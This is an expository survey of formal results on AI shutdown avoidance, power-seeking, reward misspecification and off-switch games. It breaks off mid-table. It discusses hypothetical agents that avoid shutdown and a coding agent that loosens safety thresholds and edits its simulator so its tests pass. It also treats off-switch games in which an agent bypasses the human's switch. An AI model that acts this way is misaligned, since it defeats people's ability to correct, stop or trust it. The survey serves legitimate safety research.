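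Retargetability is the property that changing a decision-maker's parameters changes which outcomes it brings about. To define it exactly, let θ be the parameters, such as the reward for each outcome. Let A and B be two groups of outcomes, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the decision-maker brings about an outcome in A. A permutation φ rearranges the entries of θ, for example by swapping the rewards of two outcomes. The decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that, for every θ,

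if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ)

In other words, the same rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.

Suppose a warehouse robot can end its shift by shutting down, sweeping, stacking shelves or washing windows. These outcomes have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order, and the robot always chooses the one with the highest reward. If shutdown has the reward of 10, the designers can make the robot choose any of the tasks instead by swapping that task's reward with shutdown's.

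| Rewards | Off | Sweep | Stack | Wash | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Off |
| Swap off and sweep | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Sweep |
| Swap off and stack | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | Stack |
| Swap off and wash | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Wash |

There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards. In 6 of them, shutdown gets the 10 and the robot switches itself off. Swapping the 10 with each of the other three rewards turns each of these 6 assignments into three in which the robot stays on. No two swaps give the same result, because the position of the 10 shows which swap produced it. The robot therefore stays on in 18 assignments, three times as many as those in which it switches itself off.

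Turner and Tadepalli prove this for any decision-maker with n suitable permutations. Each permutation must turn a setting that favours A into one that favours B, the new setting must be among those allowed, and different permutations must never lead to the same setting. Then, among all the allowed rearrangements of any θ,

(number that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A)

Most arrangements of rewards favour the larger group of outcomes because the highest reward can fall on more of them. In the paper's introductory example, the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player in one outcome, and the player survives to eat a cherry or an apple in the other two. Two thirds of the arrangements favour survival. Such fractions are probabilities only if every arrangement is equally likely.

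### What retargetability means for steering

The formal definition of retargetability includes some systems that nobody can redirect. A robot that picks one of the four outcomes at random counts as retargetable, although nobody can steer it. It ends up in group B three times out of four whatever the rewards are, so no reward setting favours A and the condition holds trivially. Turner and Tadepalli's example of a decision-maker that is not retargetable is one that always makes the same choice. A robot that always switches itself off would fit that description, and nobody could steer it either.

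By contrast, designers can steer the robot that picks the highest reward to any of the four outcomes. This makes the robot useful, but it is also why the swaps work. An agent that is highly steerable through its rewards will therefore avoid shutdown under most of the rewards it could have, so steerability can make an agent less deferential.

However, designers choose the rewards, and the 6 arrangements that lead to shutdown are as easy to write down as the other 18. But a robot that valued being off above everything else would never do any work, so the designers need it to prefer shutdown only when somebody asks for it. They could also fit a power switch that works whatever the rewards are. The robot would then still be retargetable among its tasks, but changing its rewards would not affect whether the switch turned it off. Another approach is to make the agent unsure what people want, which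 may give it a reason to let them switch it off.

Capability affects the count because it determines which outcomes an agent can reach. If the robot can only switch itself off or sweep, half of the arrangements favour staying on. Learning to stack shelves raises the share to two thirds, and learning to wash windows as well raises it to three quarters. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple. The DQN algorithm explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items cannot get its agent to go anywhere else. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms could learn to fetch a sword if the designers swapped the rewards for the sword and the key. Go-Explore, which explores much further, should be more retargetable still.

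Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are generally more retargetable. If so, more capable agents would avoid shutdown under a larger share of possible rewards. This is the closest the theory comes to predicting a negative correlation between capability and controllability, and that prediction depends on how designers and training select among those rewards.

### Agents that choose imperfectly or see only part of the world

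The result does not require an agent to choose the best outcome. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends it to agents that always choose the worst outcome, that choose at random among those that are good enough, or that draw a few outcomes at random and take the best. It also covers agents that follow the temperature rule, in which a lower τ makes the best outcome more likely. With the same four rewards, the warehouse robot would switch itself off with these probabilities:

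| Temperature τ | Off has the highest reward | Off has the lowest reward | Average over all 24 arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 15% | 25% |
| 1 | 98% | 0.004% | 25% |

The average stays at 25% because each of the four outcomes takes every position equally often. Making the robot more precise therefore makes the choice of reward matter more, but doesn't make shutdown less likely on average across the arrangements. With a high temperature, the designers cannot get the robot to switch itself off more than 39% of the time. With a low temperature, they can get it to do so almost every time, but a mistake in the reward can mean it almost never does.

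The result depends on what the parameters describe. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible actions. Suppose it will die unless it chooses to climb down a ladder. Most ways of assigning rewards to final outcomes favour climbing down, because the player can then reach many more outcomes. But if the rewards are assigned to the first action, most assignments favour one of the other four, and the player dies. The tendency to keep options open therefore comes from goals that concern consequences. Turner and Tadepalli say that retargetability over actions seems less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

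The theorem requires only a rule that turns parameters into probabilities of outcomes, so it does not assume that the agent sees the whole state of the world. In the Montezuma's Revenge analysis, Turner and Tadepalli assign rewards to what appears on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room, so most reward functions favour leaving. But Turner and Tadepalli do not yet see how to apply the theorem to partially observable processes with infinitely many states. Poor observation could also make an agent harder to retarget, since the designers cannot redirect it to an outcome it cannot find.

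Tarsney uses a more general framework, in which an agent with a random utility function moves through a tree of choices and chance events. He proves that the agent is more likely than not to choose a branch that offers every prospect that another branch offers, plus new ones. This result supports the argument about shutdown if an agent that stays on can always do nothing, which gives it the same prospects as being off.

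Many other choices have no such ranking. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other option lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. If the agent values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, the first option is worth 1 and the second 5/6. If it values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0, the first option is worth 1/3 and the second 1/2. Nobody can say which option the agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is easier to predict for agents that could gain nearly absolute power than for agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

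### Whether training selects goals evenly

Engineers train an agent with rewards that reflect what they want rather than choosing its goals at random, so a count of all possible goals may be a poor guide to the goal it acquires. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accept this objection and adjust the argument to count only training-compatible goals, which are the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal.

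One example is an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit the training perfectly. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Training does not directly constrain the rewards of states that the agent never visited. Swapping those rewards turns one training-compatible goal into another, so the permutation argument applies again. Suppose the warehouse robot moves to a new building, where it can switch itself off or go to any of three rooms and stay there. For each compatible goal that favours shutdown, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the rooms gives a compatible goal that favours staying on. With n such rooms, at least n compatible goals favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown. Krakovna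 and Kramar express this as a share of compatible goals, which is at least n/(n + 1), or 75% for three rooms.

The proof assumes that the robot receives the reward for being off only once but can collect a room's reward repeatedly. It also requires a high enough discount factor γ, which sets the weight of future rewards. If the off switch is one move away and a room is six moves away, staying in the room gives its reward γ⁵/(1 − γ) times the weight of the reward for being off. This ratio must exceed 1, and it is about 95 if γ is 0.99 but only 0.06 if γ is 0.5. The proof also assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that rewards are never negative and that the agent cannot get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

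The most doubtful assumption is that training picks at random among the compatible goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that this kind of result still relies on an idealisation, but one about compatibility with training instead of optimality. Neural networks tend to treat new situations like the familiar ones they resemble. If the robot switched itself off on request every evening in the old warehouse, it would probably do the same in the new one, although the proof gives that outcome no special weight. CoinRun shows that the agent may rely on the wrong resemblance, but even there its behaviour was far from random.

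Thorstad makes a similar objection to the earlier theorem on optimal policies, and thinks that much of it applies to the later ones. He imagines a person who can help an old lady across the road or rob her, and who values helping far more. If the two values were swapped, the person would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more ways of rearranging the values so that a crime ranks highest, but it does not make this person more likely to commit one. Similarly, the number of bad options might not affect an agent that has learned its values reasonably well.

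Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeller describes shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the warehouse robot had nine such states instead of one, it would have twelve possible outcomes, and 75% of the arrangements would favour Dreamland. If the count predicts behaviour, designers can make agents harmless by adding more of these states. But the number of states was never good evidence about shutdown if a sensible agent would treat all nine as much the same.

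A defender of the counting argument could answer that an agent's goals are likely to depend on the differences between the outcomes open to a working robot, but not on the differences between the dreams. That is plausible, but it requires knowing something about the agent's goals, which the counting argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The theorems are still a useful warning that a reward chosen without regard to shutdown can easily favour avoiding it, but they do not give the probability that a trained agent will avoid shutdown.

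Thorstad's other main objection is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. This objection matters more for forecasts of catastrophe than for controllability. A robot that prevents people from switching it off so that it can finish sweeping is already out of control, even if it has no goal beyond sweeping.

Training could also make the problem worse than a random draw of goals would. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an advanced agent with unwanted goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the unwanted goals. Thorstad expects training to reduce the problem instead, because he thinks capable learners will acquire better values from imperfect training. The disagreement is about which goals training reinforces when several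 produce the same behaviour, so counting possible goals cannot settle it.

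## Theorems on strong optimisation of a wrong objective

Other theorems assume that the agent pursues exactly the proxy reward its designer wrote, so the question of which goal training produces does not arise. They describe how the true reward changes as the agent gets better at optimising the proxy. Such an agent is easy to steer in the sense that a new proxy would redirect it at once. People can still lose control of it, because the designer may be unable to write down what they want.

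### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy reward includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

For example, a warehouse robot has four units of resources to divide between delivery speed, x, and maintenance, y, so x + y cannot exceed 4. Maintenance can be negative, which means the robot strips parts from working machines to go faster. The manager's true utility is 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, so each extra unit of either attribute is worth less than the one before. The proxy reward is speed alone.

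| Speed (proxy reward) | Maintenance | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

A robot too weak to push speed beyond 2 only improves the warehouse, but a stronger robot with the same reward undoes that improvement and then makes the warehouse worse than it was at the start. If maintenance can fall without limit, so can the manager's utility.

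The main theorem gives the exact condition under which fully optimising an incomplete proxy guarantees a loss of utility. The condition concerns the set of feasible states with utility at least u. If this set is compact for every u, which here means bounded, then fully optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility down to any given u or below, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some u, there is a proxy that the robot can optimise fully without this guaranteed loss. The result holds whichever attributes the designer includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

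In the warehouse, the set is compact because the manager's utility has diminishing returns. If the utility were x + y, the robot could trade maintenance for speed forever and the total would stay at 4, so the incomplete proxy would do no harm. The result also depends on how far maintenance can fall. If the robot could not strip machines for parts, maintenance would stop at zero and the utility would end at 0.94, where it began. The theorem is therefore most worrying when the proxy leaves out something that can get very bad, such as safety.

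Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two because the others are harder to measure. As the system optimises this reward, total utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens when the designers reward any other pair of attributes.

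*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) derives a related result from five axioms: an optimised agent puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation does not cover. This is a milder failure than a collapse in utility. Wang and Huang argue that coverage shrinks towards zero as agents get more tools, because the number of ways to combine tools grows faster than the evaluators' budget. For example, 5 tools form 10 pairs, while 500 tools form 124,750. An evaluator who can run ten checks per tool can therefore cover every pair with 5 tools, but only 4% of pairs with 500. They also conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents would switch from gaming the evaluation to damaging it, but they support this with only a partial analysis.

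### How much a designer would have to specify

An obvious remedy is to add the missing attributes to the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information a designer would have to supply before a very capable agent could safely optimise the resulting reward.

The example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. The true reward r* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1, and the proxy reward r̂ is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulation tests. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

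The designer sets the proxy reward first. The agent then learns the probability of each outcome under each policy and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Most power cuts on this grid happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and the equipment shuts itself down. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds to reduce the number of cuts, and edits the simulator so the code still passes its tests. Both changes raise the proxy reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could forbid these two tricks once it knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to rule out in advance.

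One measure of the designer's contribution is the mutual information I(r*; r̂) between the true reward r* and the proxy r̂, which is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. If eight reward functions are equally likely to be the true one, the mutual information is 3 bits when the proxy reveals which one it is and 0 when the proxy is unrelated to it. A k-bit message from the designer can convey at most k bits about the true reward, whether the message is a line of code or a large set of human ratings.

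The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the highest expected true reward from a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with an untrained network, for instance, falls over and lies still, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the highest expected true reward from competent optimisation of a reward function unrelated to either. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function might rearrange the world into something no person would want. The argument concerns cases where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, V†, between the two.

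Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

where D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best unrelated reward function. Each outcome has an average probability, taken over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages. The theorem also requires that the true reward be independent of what the environment makes possible, and that the rewards of different outcomes be independent draws from the same distribution.

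The factor D grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because picking one out takes more information. The factor 1/p multiplies that amount because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible. In a simplified version of the proof, every outcome belongs to one of L = 1/p groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The proxy must therefore give the highest reward to a safe outcome in nearly every group, and since the groups are independent, information about one does not help with the others.

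In this simplified version, an outcome is worth 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, and σ̄ drops out of the formula. With a threshold of 0.5, the designer needs at least the following amounts of information:

| Share of outcomes that are safe | Chance that an outcome is attainable | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 kilobytes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.5 megabytes |
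| 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1 million | 62 gigabytes |

Supplying half a megabyte is no obstacle, but whether the actual requirement is prohibitive depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the theorem does not establish. Picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing it in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about ten bits are enough, however long the full description is. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes to cover every contingency. The terabyte estimate makes sense only on the assumption that safe outcomes are an astronomically small share of the total, which may be true if most conceivable logs describe a world in chaos.

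### Rewards that generalise

The least realistic condition in Theorem 1 is that rewards are independent across outcomes. A blackout that is terrible on Monday will also be terrible on Tuesday, and a reward model trained on human ratings can learn this from a few examples.

Theorem 2 allows for some generalisation by dividing the outcomes into known cells. The true reward is constant within each cell and independent between cells, so a designer who specifies the reward of one outcome also specifies it for the rest of the cell. The formula is the same, except that p is now the highest average probability of reaching a cell rather than a single outcome.

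How much this helps depends on whether the outcomes in a cell are attainable together. If either all of them are attainable or none are, reaching the cell is no easier than reaching one of its members, so the multiplier stays as large as before. Marklund and colleagues think this is close to the truth and conclude that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. But if a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with probability 1 in 1,000 independently of the rest, at least one is attainable 63% of the time, and the multiplier falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. A broad category such as "the grid keeps working" might be like this, since an agent that fails to reach one version of it can often reach another.

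The other condition, that what people want is independent of what is possible, is also doubtful. People already live in the environment, and many safe outcomes resemble the present and are easy to reach. A designer might therefore give the agent a short instruction to leave most things as they are, although "most things" is hard to define for an agent that looks for loopholes.

### Limiting capability by the right amount

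If a designer cannot supply enough information, a weaker agent may be safer. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, covers an agent that starts by picking at random among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. Training then moves it towards policies with a higher proxy reward, but a penalty limits how far it can go. The probability of each policy becomes proportional to

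(starting probability) × exp(λ × expected proxy reward)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. For any information budget above zero, however small, there is a proxy within the budget and a positive value of λ that together give the agent a higher expected true reward than the contemporary value. The only substantial condition is that some of the starting policies can turn out better than others.

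Suppose the coding agent has 1,000 possible policies that nobody can tell apart in advance. 500 of them change nothing important, with a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0. Another 499 make the grid more reliable, with a true reward of 0.8 and a proxy reward of 1. The last one loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator, with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 3.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the harmful policy | Expected true reward |
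|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 44% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 98% | −0.96 |

A little optimisation pressure helps because there are many good policies and only one harmful one. With more pressure, the exponential term outweighs the greater number of good policies. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a similar pattern for language models, in which the effect of errors in the proxy grows exponentially as the designer relaxes the penalty for moving away from the original model.

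Theorem 3 shows that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but not how to find them. The proof's proxy is a scaled-down copy of the true reward with random noise added. This noise is not systematically biased towards bad policies, but a real proxy might be. The improvement over the contemporary value could also be tiny.

The usual penalty does not always protect against a bad proxy. This penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the agent's probabilities have moved from their starting values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that its protection depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. Suppose a language model raises the chance of one strange answer from one in a million to one in a hundred. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but if the proxy overrates that answer by a million points, the average score rises by about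 10,000 while the model becomes no more useful. When enormous errors are common enough, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true utility than the original model. Relaxing the penalty can make true utility arbitrarily high if such errors are rare enough. Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found errors of the safer kind, but they warn that future reward sources may differ.

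### When to stop training

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a rule for how far to optimise a proxy reward. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy's point through the shape in roughly the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

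Let θ be the angle between the proxy and true rewards, after removing any differences that cannot affect which policy is better. If θ is less than 90°, the true reward rises at first. But when the path reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and run along that side. If the path then makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. If that angle is more than 90°, the true reward falls.

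The rule is to stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector)

For θ = 30°, the stopping threshold, sin θ, is 0.5. A path that has turned by 50° still gains proxy reward at 0.64 of the maximum rate, so it is safe to continue. After a turn of 70°, the rate is 0.34 of the maximum and the true reward may be falling, so training should stop. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the rate of gain falls steadily during training, stopping when it reaches sin θ times the maximum is best in the worst case over all true rewards within θ of the proxy.

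The experiments used small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so strong optimisation of a wrong reward often did no harm. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimisation when any of the possible true rewards would fall, even if most would still rise.

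This rule is more useful in practice than Goldilocks' law because a designer can apply it, but doing so requires an upper limit on θ. If the limit is too low, the result may be as bad as training without the rule. Together, the two results imply that in a large environment, early stopping will usually keep an agent harmless but nearly useless if its proxy carries little information about the true reward. Such a proxy will usually be at almost 90° to the true reward, so the rule stops training at the first side of the shape. Up to that point, an agent with θ = 85° would have gained true reward at only 9% of the rate possible with a perfect proxy.

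Another way to limit an agent is to restrict its choice of policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, by Skalse and colleagues (2022), calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects and restates their theorems, showing that when an agent can adjust its policy continuously, a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. With a finite list of policies, an imperfect but unhackable proxy exists except in some degenerate cases.

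Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, B or C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 2. No switch from one route to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. But if the robot can choose at random, it might take route A 40% of the time and route C 60% of the time, for a true reward of 2.2 and a proxy reward of 1.6. Switching from this mixture to route B raises the proxy reward to 2 but lowers the true reward to 2, so allowing random choices makes the same proxy hackable.

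All these limits keep an agent from doing harm with a bad reward by making it worse at pursuing any reward, so they do not show that controllability can be separated from capability.

### What changes when people can revise the objective

No one appears to have published a reply to Marklund and colleagues yet. They say the main restriction is the fixed objective, because a designer could give feedback while the agent works and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

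In the simplified version of Theorem 1, revising the reward can remove the multiplier. A designer who learns which group of outcomes is attainable needs a safe outcome only from that group. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and one in a million is attainable, the minimum falls from 4 million bits to 4 bits. This works only if the designer learns which outcomes are attainable before the agent acts, and if the agent accepts the new reward. The full theorem has no counterpart for revisable objectives, so it is an open question how much protection revision gives in general.

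Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove results about revising the reward. If the robot is efficient, meaning it never destroys resources for no gain, the person can reward whatever matters most at the moment and change the reward as the situation changes. At the start, the warehouse manager would gain much more from extra speed than from extra maintenance, so she rewards speed. If the robot shifts one unit an hour and she checks it every hour, she can stop it after two hours, when utility peaks at 1.50. But a robot that shifts eight units an hour takes utility to −14 before her first check. The guarantee therefore holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and a more capable robot can break that condition even if it never resists correction.

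The guarantee also fails if the robot is wasteful. If it might wreck every machine for a tiny increase in speed, the best result the manager can guarantee is to gain nothing, by switching it off immediately. But if the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, a suitable proxy cannot do harm, and combining this restriction with regular revision leads to the best possible state. However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that keeping a large and unknown set of attributes constant is very difficult. Their interactive results also assume, rather than prove, that the robot always accepts a new reward or an order to switch off.

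*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) goes further and removes the fixed objective. A person and an assistant share a reward over many rounds, but only the person knows the current preference, which can change from round to round. The assistant has to infer what to do from the person's actions. If it makes a mistake in one round, it can do better in another. It is too late to revise after a catastrophe, so theorems about irreversible mistakes need a stricter standard. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

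The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) acts alone when a situation resembles ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. The aim is for the total shortfall between its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's, not just the average shortfall per step, to shrink towards zero as the task gets longer. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. This agent can learn to do well when new situations are close enough to familiar ones, but it has no safe way to find out which actions are worth taking when every situation is far from anything familiar.

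Marklund and colleagues' theorems also leave out rewards for the actions themselves. A company could train its coding agent to imitate good engineers, or penalise any edit to the simulator, whatever the result. Imitation alone would not teach the agent to do things no engineer knows how to do, and the main attraction of rewarding outcomes is that it can.

The theorems also do not directly cover most deployed systems, whose developers stop training early and then freeze the parameters. A frozen model does not explicitly maximise a reward while it runs. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial training produces, but they do not settle when a frozen system behaves as if it were maximising an objective.

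## When the human and the agent see different things

Revising an agent's reward helps only if the agent accepts the revision, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed that it would. *The Off-Switch Game*, an earlier paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), works out when an agent would have a reason to let a person stop it. An agent that aims to serve someone but is unsure what she wants has such a reason, because it can learn something useful from her decision to press the switch. This argument assumes that she knows everything the agent knows, and it changes considerably when she doesn't.

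### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and its owner. The robot is considering an action that has value U to the owner. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first. It can act immediately, which bypasses the off switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce its plan and wait, and the owner then either lets it act or switches it off. The robot's payoff is the owner's utility, so it has no interest of its own in staying on.

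Suppose a robot plans to clear out a storeroom. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner regards the contents as rubbish and a 30% chance that she wants to keep them. Clearing the room is worth 10 to her in the first case and −10 in the second, so clearing it without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and the owner always decides correctly, she will let it clear the room only when she regards the contents as rubbish, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot therefore gains 3 on average by not disabling its off switch.

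In general, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the owner lets the robot act when the action is worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner is rational, which here means that she allows exactly those actions that do her no harm, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either above or below zero. The proof follows the standard argument that free information cannot hurt a decision-maker, because the owner's choice reveals the sign of U.

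The gain exists only because the owner's choice depends on U. A random power cut carries no information about the storeroom, so a robot that could prevent power cuts would do at least as well by preventing them and choosing for itself whether to clear the room or switch off. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to add a shutdown provision to a given utility function, but at best this made the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

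### How the gain shrinks

Let p be the robot's confidence that clearing the room is right, with p at least one half, and let e be the probability that the owner makes the wrong decision. Waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so the gain from waiting is 10(1 − p − e).

| Robot's confidence | Owner never errs | Owner errs 5% of the time | Owner errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
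| 70% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |

The robot waits only if the owner's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. This is the most direct theoretical link between capability and deference. A robot that gets better at working out what its owner wants moves down the table. Its reason to defer weakens, but it never gains a reason to disable the switch if she never errs. If she errs even 5% of the time, a robot that is 99% sure expects to do better by disabling it. A more capable robot is not necessarily more certain, though, since it may take on unfamiliar jobs.

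Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse an owner who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the owner becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and a correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the same number of corrections came at random, and the first is what it gains because corrections depend on the action's value. For an owner who never errs and a mean of 1, the net gain is 0.40 when σ is 2, 0.08 when σ is 1 and 0.004 when σ is 0.5.

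Sometimes the robot should not defer to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether to stop, so it would be irresponsible to give her an off switch.

Making a robot permanently unsure to keep it deferential can make it less useful, because a robot that cannot tell which job is worth doing will often ask permission for the wrong one. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most valuable to its owner when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

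### The File Deletion Game

In the storeroom example, the owner knew everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. They have the same moves as before and still share a payoff.

In their main example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent obtains some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. Only the agent knows which kind it has. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

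| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. On version 1.0, running the code has an average payoff of −1, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, the average is +2, so she agrees. The code runs only in the two cells of the bottom row, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Under the best pair of policies, the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The user makes the same choices as before, refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. All of the improvement comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have refused because she could not rule out a crash.

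The agent therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and the two want the same thing. Neither could do as well deciding alone. An agent that never asked would earn 1/2, since it could not tell when modern code was safe. If the two could share what they know, they would earn 2.

Under the best pair of policies, the user can also infer from being asked that the code is modern, because she knows the agent's policy. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication.

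### When one side knows more

Garber and colleagues call an agent's observation redundant if it adds nothing about the state of the world to what the human has observed:

P(state | human's observation, agent's observation) = P(state | human's observation)

Their Proposition 4.3 shows that there is a best pair of policies in which the agent always waits if its own observations are redundant, and one in which it never waits if the human's are. This holds even if neither side sees the whole state. For example, a robot with a blurred copy of its supervisor's video feed can always leave the decision to her, even if the video misses half the building.

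The original game is an example of the first case, because the owner knew U and the robot had nothing to add. An agent moves towards the second case when it gains sensors or reads documents faster than its supervisor can. At that extreme, better observation removes the agent's reason to defer. But people can't steer an agent as well when it observes less, as the hotel robot showed. Better observation can therefore make an agent easier to direct and also less inclined to let anyone stop it.

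### Why more information can mean less deference

An agent does not always defer more when the human learns more, as a variant of the File Deletion Game shows. The user has one of three versions, the code is of type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| User's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

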